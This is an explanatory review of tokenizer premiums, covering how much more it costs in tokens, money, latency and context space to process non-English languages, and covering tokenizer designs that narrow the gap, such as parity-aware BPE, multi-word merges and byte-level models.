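FLORES-200 is an imperfect basis for comparison. Petrov and colleagues note that it contains many English-language names and institutions, which may favour English, and that a sentence can have several good translations of different lengths. Some translators also worked from Spanish, French, Russian or Arabic instead of English. These flaws could matter for a premium of 1.2, but they are far too small to explain one of 5 or 15.

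### Why the texts must be translations of each other

Researchers who lack parallel text sometimes compare tokens per character instead. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) did this with Wikipedia articles written separately in each language. It found that the tokenizer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needs 0.9 times as many tokens per character for French as for English, and 2.1 times as many for Chinese. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) ran the same tokenizer on news articles and their professional translations and found the opposite order, with 1.55 times as many tokens for French as for English and 0.95 times as many for Chinese.

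A Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, so a Chinese translation has far fewer characters and can use more tokens for each without needing more in total. The French translations had 18% more characters than the English originals, and a count of tokens per character leaves out this extra length. The two French results also differ because they come from different texts. Even per character, the translated news needed 1.31 times as many tokens in French as in English.

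Tokens per word, another common measure, has a similar fault because it ignores differences in word count. In one collection of social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters, mixed with English), GPT-4o's tokenizer averages 1.61 tokens per word, 18% more than the 1.36 for the English translations. But the Hinglish posts also have 8% more words, so they need 28% more tokens in total.

Counting tokens per word can also overstate the premium in languages that express more in each word. If a sentence has 10 words and 12 tokens in English, and 6 words and 15 tokens in another language, the second language has 2.1 times as many tokens per word but a premium of only 1.25. Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats whole phrases as words. Chiu counted 91 tokens per Japanese "word" for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

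This affects the estimate, given earlier, that Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English on GPT-5. Somide used the FLORES sentences but compared tokens per word. Amharic often attaches words such as "the" and "to" to other words, so a translation usually has fewer words than the English, and the true ratio for the same text is probably lower than 7.4.

### The first measurements

Petrov and colleagues applied the formula to 17 tokenizers, three of which are in the table. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-2's, and XLM-R's vocabulary was built for many languages.

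| Premium over English | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 | 0.97 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 | 1.16 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.18 |
| Shan | 18.76 | 15.05 | 4.43 |

With GPT-4, even the languages closest to English in token count needed about 50% more tokens than English for the same text. Shan, spoken mainly in eastern Myanmar, needed the most. The Shan word for "you" is a consonant with three marks attached. GPT-4's tokenizer has no entry for the combination, so it uses nine tokens where the English word takes one.

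Tokenizers built for other languages also needed relatively few tokens for English. The tokenizer of CamemBERT, a French model, needed 1.2 times as many tokens for English as for French, but 1.59 times as many for Catalan, which is much closer to French. The tokenizer of MuRIL, a model for 16 Indian languages and English, used the fewest tokens for English. Petrov and colleagues think this is because documents in other languages contain a lot of English.

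The researchers left out any language in which more than 10% of the characters became unknown tokens, since discarding text makes the token count misleadingly low. FlanT5, a Google model, had premiums of only 1.37 to 3.41 because its tokenizer exceeded that limit for more than 40% of the languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Shan.

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT needed up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script. In standard tests they ran across 22 languages, summarising news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English. Languages tended to need more tokens when their main country had a lower Human Development Index, so premiums also tended to be higher where people were poorer.

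### Indian languages in 2026

Newer tokenizers have much larger vocabularies, and the number of extra tokens has dropped sharply for many languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured nine public tokenizers on the 25 Indian language-script pairs in FLORES-200.

| Premium over English | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
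| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the median token premium over English fell from 4.98 to 1.82. Odia's premium fell by more than half but is still almost three times Bengali's, and Santali's rose. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs about 80% more tokens than English, so script does not fully explain the premium.

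Arimbur and colleagues work for Havon AI, a company that has developed its own tokenizer for these languages, but anyone can repeat the counts with their published code. Their figure for Odia on GPT-4 matches the one Petrov and colleagues reported three years earlier.

The fall has also changed whether people use more tokens by writing in their own script than in Latin letters. The researchers compared 10,000 Wikipedia passages in each of 12 South Asian languages with versions that native speakers had typed in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin versions needed a quarter to a half as many tokens. With GPT-4o's, the two versions needed about the same number in most languages. With the newer Sarvam tokenizers, the Latin versions usually needed more.

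### Judging a tokenizer against its own English

A tokenizer can have a low premium for a language because it encodes that language efficiently or because it encodes English inefficiently. Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English sentences. Its Hindi premium of 1.14 is lower than the 1.31 of the later Sarvam models only because it uses more tokens for English than they do.

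Arimbur and colleagues correct for this by dividing every count by GPT-4o's count for English. This multiplies Sarvam-1's premium by 1.17, which gives 1.33 for Hindi. The later Sarvam models also come to 1.33, so a Hindi sentence takes the same number of tokens on all of them.

The ratio to the same tokenizer's English count measures the inequality between a product's customers who write in English and those who write in another language. Ratios with a common denominator show which tokenizer needs the fewest tokens for a given language, which a Hindi speaker choosing between products would want to know. That speaker would also need to compare the products' prices per token.

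### French, Claude and Gemini

Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes the tokenizers of its main commercial models. Serval measured Claude through a free Anthropic service that counts the tokens in a message. He sent the sentences one at a time and subtracted the seven tokens that the service adds to each message. The results apply to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, which share a tokenizer. Anthropic describes the service's counts as estimates.

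For Gemini, the closest substitute is Gemma 3, an open Google model that uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0. Later versions of Gemini may use a different one. The table gives premiums measured on about 2,000 English news sentences and their professional translations.

| Premium over English | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
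| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 | not measured |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 | not measured |

French needs more tokens than Chinese for the same text on every tokenizer in the table except that of Mistral, a French company. Of these tokenizers, Mistral's has the lowest token premium for French and by far the highest for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. French is still one of the better-served languages. Across the 124 sets of translations Serval measured, the median premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer.

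Part of the French premium comes from the length of the text, as the premium is the product of two ratios:

premium = (characters in French / characters in English) × (tokens per character in French / tokens per character in English)

For GPT-4o, the two ratios are 1.18 and 1.15, which multiply to 1.36. Only the second depends on the tokenizer, although Serval cautions that this split does not prove a cause. A vocabulary with longer French entries could make up for the extra characters.

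Claude needs moderately more tokens for French than for English, but it splits all text more finely than the other tokenizers. The English sentences took 84,000 tokens on Claude and 52,000 to 54,000 on the others. The French sentences took 122,000 on Claude, about 70% more than the 71,000 on Mistral's tokenizer, although the ratio of French to English tokens differs by only about 10% between the two. Prices per token from different companies are therefore not comparable, and a customer would have to compare the cost of processing the same document. Serval also has a rival product, a tokenizer designed for French.

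### Other European languages and tutoring text

Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured tokens per word on translated news, averaged over six tokenizers. English needed 1.23, Spanish 1.46, Polish 2.25, Finnish 2.99 and Greek 3.09. Ratios between these figures can differ from the premiums for the same text, because languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing. French needed 1.52 tokens per word, which is 1.24 times the English figure and lower than any of the French premiums in the table above. For Finnish, the ratio probably overstates the premium, because Finnish expresses with word endings much of what English expresses with separate words.

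Tokens per word is a more reliable measure for closely related languages, whose words hold similar amounts of information. Ukrainian needed 2.66 tokens per word, about 17% more than Polish or Czech. Ovcharov attributes this to a shortage of Ukrainian in the text used to build the vocabularies. For some languages, the choice of tokenizer mattered even more. Greek ranged from 2.29 tokens per word on Llama 4 to 5.73 on Qwen3, a Chinese model.

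Premiums also depend on the subject. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short pieces of beginners' help with the programming language Python. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali averaged 1.56 times as many tokens as English and Hindi 1.72 times, whereas Bengali had the higher premium in FLORES-200. The translators kept code and error names in English, as Bengali programming teachers do, and this lowered the premium. Among the longer pieces, those written mostly in Bengali script averaged 1.79, compared with 1.50 for all the longer pieces.

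The highest figure was 2.37 for Yoruba, a Nigerian language that uses Latin letters with marks for tone. This figure is less certain because the Yoruba text was machine-translated and the researchers checked it only for obvious faults. They also averaged the ratios of separate items, so short phrases affect the figure more than they would affect a bill.

### What the premium costs

Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-support service that handles 100,000 chats a month. They assumed that each English chat would use 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens, for a monthly total of 80 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the bill is $200 + $400 = $600, or about 56,640 rupees at the November 2026 exchange rate. The bill for another language is this amount multiplied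 by that language's premium.

| Language | Monthly cost on GPT-4o, in rupees |
|---|---|
| English | 56,640 |
| Hindi | 89,145 |
| Marathi | 102,829 |
| Odia | 283,601 |

This estimate for a hypothetical service assumes that chats need the same proportion of extra tokens as Wikipedia sentences and that the model replies in the customer's language. Many services also send fixed English instructions with every chat, and these take the same number of tokens whatever the customer's language. If they made up half of the input, the Marathi bill would be about 1.68 times the English one instead of 1.82.

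Prices differ more between models than between languages. The same service in English would cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, where the service would cost only about 5,100 rupees even in Odia. A business that can switch models may therefore save more by switching than it loses to the language premium, if the cheaper model's answers are good enough. Arimbur and colleagues did not measure whether they are.

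Because most providers charge in dollars, a weak currency adds to the cost. Somide calculates that the same English workload cost 51% more in Nigerian naira in June 2026 than in January 2024. The extra tokens that other languages need multiply this higher cost.

### Longer waits

A model generates its answer one token at a time, so generation time grows in proportion to the premium. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token answer in English takes 4 seconds, and the same answer in a language with a premium of 5 takes 20 seconds.

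Reading is much less affected. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a model that reads text but does not write it, on all the FLORES sentences. The time rose linearly with the number of tokens. Shan has about 19 times as many tokens as English but took only about twice as long, apparently because much of the time did not depend on the length of the text.

The extra tokens also raise the cost of training a model. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the training cost, because models compare each token with all the others in a text. This estimate is probably too high, because developers normally cut training text into blocks of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens make twice as many blocks and roughly double the cost.

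### Less room for text

A context window holds less in a language with a high premium:

English-equivalent capacity = context window / premium

If a language needs five times as many tokens as English for the same text, a context window holds only a fifth as much text in that language. GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Odia text as would take about 25,500 tokens in English.

In 2023, the extra tokens made some uses of ChatGPT impossible. Its context window was 4,096 tokens, and Ahia and colleagues wanted to put worked examples before each question, which usually improves the answer. For most of the Telugu and Amharic articles in their summarisation test, not even one example would fit. ChatGPT generally did better with examples in other languages, so Telugu and Amharic speakers probably missed an improvement that others got.

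Context windows are now much larger, but a long session can still fill them. Serval simulated an AI agent that receives 5,000 tokens of new English text at each step and sends the model the whole history every time. The same text in French needs 1.41 times as many tokens, so the history fills a 128,000-token window at step 19 instead of step 26.

The price per token can also jump. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. The French session passes that limit at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those steps, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. By the time the English session reaches the limit, the French one has cost 112% more in total, compared with 41% more at the start. The simulation leaves out providers' discounts for text they have already processed, and assumes that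 Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same French premium as Gemma 3.

### Whether extra tokens make answers worse

Models usually give worse answers in the languages that need the most tokens, but the extra tokens may not be the reason, because these languages also tend to have the least training text. A shortage of text raises the number of tokens needed and also makes the model worse at the language.

The evidence is mixed for Ahia and colleagues' claim that users of languages that cost more to process also get poorer results. On a fact-checking test, scores fell as cost rose (a correlation of about −0.6). On two summarisation tests, the correlation was weak, and its sign depended on how it was calculated.

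Lundin and colleagues tested the link between tokens per word and accuracy on multiple-choice questions in five school and university subjects, professionally translated into 16 African languages. They fitted a straight line relating the two for each of ten models in each subject. All 50 lines sloped downwards, but only 24 slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

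The 50 results are not fully independent, because they come from the same 16 languages, and every model is likely to do badly on a language with little training text. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from that of training data. They make a stronger claim in the abstract of the version they published at a workshop in March 2026, where they write that tokens per word "reliably predicts accuracy".

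In the same data, DeepSeek-V3 scored 34.4 points lower on average in the African languages than in English, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.9 points lower. The two models share a tokenizer, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering. The tokenizer cannot account for the difference between the models, so a good part of the gap between languages can close while the token counts stay the same.

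One analysis in Chiu's study, which appeared at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, compared the tokenizers of 22 models with the models' English test scores. No tokenizer measure predicted the scores after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the weak links shrank further once Chiu allowed for model size. This is only weak evidence that tokenizers don't matter, because the tokenizers all handle English about equally well, using 1.42 to 1.67 tokens per word.

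The share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole was the best predictor of the scores across 11 languages and seven models. Tokens per word was a much weaker predictor, and whether it was significant depended on how Chiu estimated the amount of training text in each language.

Chiu then compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, which all share one tokenizer. The tokenizer keeps 64% of English words whole but only 4% of Hindi ones. Making the model ten times larger added 34.9 points in English and 25.8 in Hindi. Across the 11 languages, those with more words kept whole tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.91). The link remained after Chiu adjusted for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. But article counts are only a rough measure of how much text in each language developers train on, and Chiu never varied the tokenizer. English may gain more from a larger model because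 Qwen's developers trained it on more English.

Better evidence comes from training several models that differ only in their tokenizers. According to Chiu, a 2024 study by Mehdi Ali and colleagues did this and found a negligible effect on English when all the models had the same amount of computing. Lundin and colleagues cite the same study as finding that a poor choice of tokenizer can raise the cost of training by 68%. These findings are compatible if a model can make up for an inefficient tokenizer with more computing. Tokenizers differ least in English, so the effect may not be negligible for Odia or Amharic. Such experiments are expensive because researchers have to train every model from scratch, and each experiment has covered only one model design.

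## Why the token gap survives equal training data, and what narrows it

Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train a model, so rebalancing the model's training text cannot change how many tokens a sentence needs. Rebalancing the text used to build the tokenizer closes much of the gap for the worst-served languages. Some of the gap remains because the rules for building the vocabulary suit some languages better than others, even when each has the same amount of text.

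### Building a vocabulary pair by pair

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way of compressing files. The procedure starts with text split into its smallest units, counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, and merges the most common pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer has chosen. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

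Churchill and Skiena demonstrate this with "she shakes shoes" in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The table follows their example but adds a rule most tokenizers use. The program first cuts the text at the spaces and keeps each space, shown as a dot, with the word after it.

| Step | Merged pair | Times it occurs | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
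| Start | | | s h e / · s h a k e s / · s h o e s | 16 |
| 1 | s + h | 3 | sh e / · sh a k e s / · sh o e s | 13 |
| 2 | · + sh | 2 | sh e / ·sh a k e s / ·sh o e s | 11 |
| 3 | e + s | 2 | sh e / ·sh a k es / ·sh o es | 9 |

Every remaining pair occurs only once. Six more merges would turn each word into a single token, reducing the sentence to three tokens. A larger vocabulary could not shorten it further, because merges cannot cross the cuts.

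Now suppose the text contains ten copies of this sentence and one sentence in another alphabet, also 16 characters long, whose most common pair occurs three times. The English pairs occur 30, 20 and 20 times in the first three rounds and 10 times in each of the next six, so the first nine merges all go to English. If the vocabulary is full after those merges, the English sentence needs 3 tokens and the other still needs 16. With one copy of each sentence, the two languages would compete equally for merges.

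### Bytes, spaces and vowel signs

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which encodes each character as one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte. Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic letters take two, and Chinese characters and the letters of most Indian scripts take three. Most tokenizers start from bytes, so an English letter is already a token, while a Hindi letter needs two merges before the tokenizer can begin joining letters into words.

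GPT-4's tokenizer has too few merges for Shan, so the Shan word for "you", for example, takes nine tokens. The word has four characters of three bytes each. Three of them begin with the same two bytes, which the tokenizer has merged, so each takes two tokens. The tokenizer has no merge for the fourth character, which takes three.

Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, tested how much UTF-8 matters when a tokenizer has many merges. They designed an encoding called SCRIPT, in which every character starts as two units, one for a block of characters from its writing system and one for its position in that block. They then built tokenizers with 256,000 merges from the same 35 GB of multilingual text, varying the encoding and the rule for splitting text before merging. The table gives tokens per character, so it can only be used to compare tokenizers within one language.

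| Encoding and splitting rule | Hindi | Thai | Punjabi | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8, GPT-4's rule | 0.506 | 0.426 | 0.605 | 0.215 |
| UTF-8, GPT-4o's rule | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.215 |
| SCRIPT, GPT-4o's rule | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.215 |

Replacing UTF-8 with SCRIPT changed almost nothing. The bytes that make up common letters appear together so often that the procedure merges them early, so the choice of starting units matters little. SCRIPT could help slightly with rarer scripts. The Shan word would start as eight units instead of twelve, and without further merges it would take eight tokens instead of nine.

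The splitting rule mattered much more. GPT-4's rule cuts words at vowel signs and similar marks, which are common in Hindi, Thai and Punjabi, and no merge can rejoin the pieces. GPT-4o's rule produced 36% fewer tokens for Hindi, 26% fewer for Thai and 18% fewer for Punjabi, and made no difference to English.

### Equal text for 97 languages

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, removed the competition between languages by training each tokenizer on a single language. They built about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, with 300 MB of text per language, and compared tokenizers with the same vocabulary size. They tried both BPE and Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and removes the least useful entries. In some runs, they gave languages with longer byte codes proportionally more text. They then counted the tokens each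 tokenizer needed for its language's version of the FLORES-200 sentences.

Token counts still varied widely between languages. BPE gave somewhat lower counts and a slightly narrower spread than Unigram. Adding text for languages with long byte codes had no measurable effect. Larger vocabularies reduced the counts, but the spread was not significantly narrower at the largest size than at the smallest. Unequal amounts of text therefore cannot be the only cause of token premiums.

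The researchers next looked for features that predicted a language's token count. The best predictor was the overlap between the tokens in its training text and those in the test sentences, which explained 24% of the variation. The share of spaces in the text explained 16%. These two features and average token length together explained only 30%.

To test whether the training text was responsible, they chose seven languages with especially high token counts: Burmese, Cebuano, Japanese, Khmer, Luxembourgish, Maltese and Mandarin Chinese. For each, they built new tokenizers from 300 MB of text that had an English translation, and compared them with English tokenizers built from the translations. The new text changed token counts by only about 1% on average, mostly at the smallest vocabulary size. They concluded that similarity between training and test text does not affect token premiums.

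That conclusion is too strong. The trial was meant to make the training text more like the test sentences, but the overlap did not rise significantly (p = 0.119), although a footnote in the paper states that it did. Without a clear increase in overlap, the trial cannot show what effect one would have. Each language also had its own set of English translations, so the content differed across the seven languages. The trial does show that switching to translated web text is a poor remedy. The main finding, that gaps remain when every language has equal text and its own vocabulary, does not depend on this trial.

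Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language worked much better. For each language, the researchers fitted a curve relating token count to vocabulary size, used it to find the size that should give 56,000 tokens for the test sentences, and built a tokenizer of that size. The variance of the token counts was about 85% lower than with one size for all languages. Some reduction was inevitable because they chose the sizes to produce equal counts, but the result confirms that the sizes needed are predictable.

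They also built tokenizers that can merge across spaces, which had lower average counts and a narrower spread at every vocabulary size they tried. The share of spaces still predicted the counts at all but one size, so this change reduced the effect of spaces without removing it. Differences in translation length and bytes per character also still mattered.

Arnett and colleagues did not train any language models, so their results concern the length and cost of text rather than the quality of answers. They note that 300 MB of training data may also be too little for tokenizers that learn long, rare, multi-word tokens.

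### Where the tokenizer's text does matter

A tokenizer that serves many languages must divide one vocabulary among them, and the mix of text it is trained on determines the division. Meta based Llama 3's vocabulary on GPT-4's and added about 27,000 entries. Churchill and Skiena measured how many more tokens other languages need than English. They averaged the ratios for single sentences, so their figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

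| Premium over English | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

Llama 3's extra vocabulary entries nearly halved the token premium for Hindi but did not change it for Telugu. They evidently included many Hindi and Vietnamese pieces and few or no Telugu ones.

Tokenizers built with Indian languages in mind also have low premiums for them. On MuRIL's tokenizer, Petrov and colleagues found premiums of 1.01 for Bengali, 1.16 for Hindi and 1.21 for Odia. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) describe a later example, Havon v3, in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*. It has 262,144 entries for about 200 languages. They gave 22 Indian languages a budget of 30 million characters each, English 120 million and other major languages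 10 million each. Their splitting rule also keeps vowel signs with their letters. Havon v3 needs 27% as many tokens as GPT-4o for Odia and 14% as many for Santali. Its premiums relative to English are about 1.3 for Odia and 1.8 for Santali, compared with 5.01 and 13.72 on GPT-4o.

*Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) also reports, from a smaller test, that tokenizers trained on equal numbers of English, Italian, French and Piedmontese samples reduced the token gap for Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy.

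### How much each cause explains

Hindi's premium on GPT-4 was 4.78. Land and Arnett's results suggest that a better splitting rule would cut the Hindi token count by 36%, which would lower the premium to about 3.1. The premium on Havon v3 is about 1.2, so most of the remaining fall probably comes from having more Hindi entries in the vocabulary. On this estimate, the splitting rule and the shortage of entries each account for a little under half of the excess over English, and the last 0.2 or so reflects the language, its spelling and its use of spaces. The estimate is rough because the 36% comes from different tokenizers, and because the effects multiply, so the shares depend on the order in which the causes are corrected.

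Odia has a premium of 12.48 on GPT-4, and nearly all of the excess comes from the vocabulary and the splitting rule, since a tokenizer trained on enough Odia text brings the premium down to about 1.3. But for French on GPT-4o, about half of the excess comes from translations being longer. Premiums above 3 are therefore mostly the result of how developers built the tokenizer, and better training text and splitting rules can remove most of them. The gaps Arnett and colleagues found with equal text are a better guide to premiums below about 1.5.

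### Larger and better-divided vocabularies

The simplest remedy is a larger vocabulary. When Arimbur and colleagues doubled Havon v3's vocabulary from 65,536 to 131,072 entries, the median token count across 204 languages fell by 9%, and a second doubling cut it by another 9%. At that rate, a language that needs a third more tokens than English would need about three doublings, an eightfold increase, to match English's current count. Adding the first entries for a language that has almost none, such as Santali, reduces its token count far more.

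Each entry also makes the model larger, because the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. With 4,096 numbers per token, 262,144 extra entries add about 1.1 billion numbers. The model must then calculate a score for every entry each time it writes a token.

Developers can instead divide a vocabulary of fixed size differently, but some languages will then need more tokens. Arimbur and colleagues tested this on Havon v5, whose vocabulary has 200,019 entries, the same number as GPT-4o's. They tripled the text for the 44 languages in which Havon still needed more tokens than GPT-4o. Havon then needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o in 185 languages, up from 160. But it no longer did so in eight of the original 160, including Greek, Korean and Polish, and its token counts rose slightly for English and for the typical Indian language. The researchers chose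 to release the earlier version.

*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a more targeted change, which adds coverage of Indian scripts to GPT-4o's tokenizer and leaves the merges for all other text unchanged.

### Letting the worst-served language choose the next merge

Ordinary BPE merges the pair that is most common in the whole text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) changed this step in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*. Before each merge, their program counts how many tokens each language needs for the same set of translated sentences. It then takes the language that needs the most tokens, merges the most common pair in that language's text, and applies that merge to every language. In the toy example above, the first English merge would reduce the English sentence to 13 tokens, so the next merge would be chosen from the other language's text, because its sentence still had 16.

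The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 as the tokens become concentrated in a few languages. With only two languages, a value of 0.064 would mean that one needed 29% more tokens than the other, and a value of 0.007 would mean 3% more. The table gives the Gini coefficients for tokenizers with 128,000 entries, built from two collections of web text, mC4 and FineWeb2.

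| Text used to build the tokenizer | Ordinary BPE | Parity-Aware BPE |
|---|---|---|
| mC4, 30 languages, unequal shares | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| mC4, 30 languages, equal shares | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| FineWeb2, 30 languages, unequal shares | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| mC4, 60 languages, unequal shares | 0.144 | 0.083 |

Giving every language the same number of documents reduced inequality by about a quarter. Changing the merge rule reduced it by 60% without changing the text. With the new rule, average compression stayed almost the same when 30 languages shared a vocabulary and worsened by about 5% when 60 did. The gaps also remained considerably wider with 60 languages than with 30.

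The program chose languages using one part of a collection of translated sentences, and the researchers measured the results on another part, so other kinds of text might show larger gaps. *MoTo* (2026), a paper on a rival method, also used this collection and found Parity-Aware BPE the most even of the tokenizers it compared, with a coefficient of 0.011.

Foroutan and colleagues also trained language models with 3 billion parameters, using a version of their method that makes the first half of its merges as ordinary BPE does. Compared with ordinary BPE, average test scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, almost always by less than the margin of error. This is weak evidence that the method does no harm, because the models were barely better than guessing in some languages. In Hindi, both models scored 33.9%, while random answers would score 30.6%.

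### Merging across spaces

Havon v4 adds to Havon v3 a second round of merges that can cross spaces, so a common phrase such as "of the" can become one token. This method, SuperBPE, is the one Arnett and colleagues used for single languages. To isolate its effect, Arimbur and colleagues built two tokenizers of 40,000 entries from the same text. The second round shortened Hindi text by 14.2% but Marathi text by only 3.0%, with French (10.8%), English (8.8%) and German (5.0%) in between. The likely reason for the difference is that Hindi keeps a lot of short grammatical words separate, while Marathi often attaches them to the noun or verb.

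With the same number of vocabulary entries as GPT-4o's tokenizer, Havon v4 uses 6.1% fewer tokens for English and fewer tokens for 161 of 204 languages, including all 25 Indian ones. Havon v3, cut to the same size, uses fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer for 133 languages but 9% more for English. With 524,288 entries, Havon v4 uses fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer for every language except German.

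Scripts without spaces, such as Khmer, Burmese and Tibetan, gain little from multi-word tokens and lose some of their earlier merges. At GPT-4o's vocabulary size, Havon v4 needs 15% more tokens for Khmer than Havon v3.

Multi-word merges can also widen the token gap between languages while reducing every language's token count. At 262,144 entries, moving from Havon v3 to Havon v4 cut the count by about 3% for Marathi and 16% for English, so Marathi went from needing about 1.16 times as many tokens as English to about 1.33 times. Arnett and colleagues saw the spread between languages shrink, but each of their tokenizers served only one language. Havon v4 had four times as much English text to learn phrases from as text in any Indian language.

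Havon v4's developers have not yet trained a language model with it, and they point out that fewer tokens do not guarantee better answers.

### Models that read bytes

Some models have no learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5, for example, reads UTF-8 bytes directly, so no language can lack vocabulary entries. Petrov and colleagues compared its token counts for other languages with those for English on FLORES-200. The ratio to English ranged from 0.87 for Yue Chinese to 3.94 for Shan, with Burmese at 3.51 and Standard Arabic at 1.60. These gaps come from the lengths of the texts and the design of UTF-8, so changing the training data cannot affect them.

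Reading bytes instead of GPT-4o tokens lowers the Shan premium from 8.10, largely by making English much longer. A Shan speaker is still worse off in absolute terms, because the Shan text gets longer too. An average English sentence in FLORES-200 takes about 131 bytes or 26 GPT-4o tokens. Given the two premiums, the same sentence in Shan takes roughly 515 bytes or 210 tokens.

*MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) changes what bytes stand for by using them to encode morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "un" or "ed". To free up codes, it writes a capital letter as a marker followed by the lowercase letter. A program then extracts 4,096 morphemes for each of 99 languages and gives each morpheme a code of two to four bytes. Texts became shorter in all 99 languages, by 1% in Vietnamese and Chinese and by almost 70% in Burmese, and the premium of the worst-served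 language fell from 3.5 to 1.7.

Models with up to 1.23 billion parameters trained on MYTE predicted text better than a ByT5 model trained for the same number of steps, in every language the researchers analysed, and matched it on tasks such as answering questions. But MYTE doesn't shorten text in a script that was missing when its designers extracted the morphemes. Santali in the Ol Chiki script stayed at 365 bytes per sentence, and its premium rose from 2.80 to 3.35 because the English sentences had become shorter.

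Other models learn where to divide the text. In *MAGNET* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a small network reads the bytes and estimates where each segment ends. The model averages its internal representations of the bytes in each segment, runs the shorter sequence through its main layers, and then expands the result back into bytes. Earlier designs aimed for the same number of bytes per segment in every language. One English sentence in the paper takes 43 bytes and its Telugu translation takes 148, so at five bytes per segment they would need about 9 and 30 segments.

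MAGNET has a separate boundary-finding network for each script. Each network's target comes from the average number of bytes per word, which is about 5 for English, 10 for Russian and 20 for Telugu. At 20 bytes per segment, the Telugu sentence would need about 7 segments. Ahia and colleagues tested the method on nine languages and found similar numbers of segments in all of them. However, each target applies to a whole script, so Yoruba or Mizo would share a target with English, which also uses Latin letters.

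H-Net learns its segments without separate networks for each script. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that H-Net outperforms standard models with tokenizers and does well on diverse languages. Strong results in many languages do not guarantee that the segments are equally long in all of them. *The Right Byte First* (2026) proposes giving models like H-Net text in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters in current use, whatever the script.

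### Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model

A developer can build a new tokenizer in hours, but a trained model cannot immediately use it. During training, the model learns an embedding for each token and how to predict which token comes next. A new token has no embedding, and the model has never predicted it. If the new tokenizer also splits familiar words differently, much of what the model has learned about those words no longer applies to its input.

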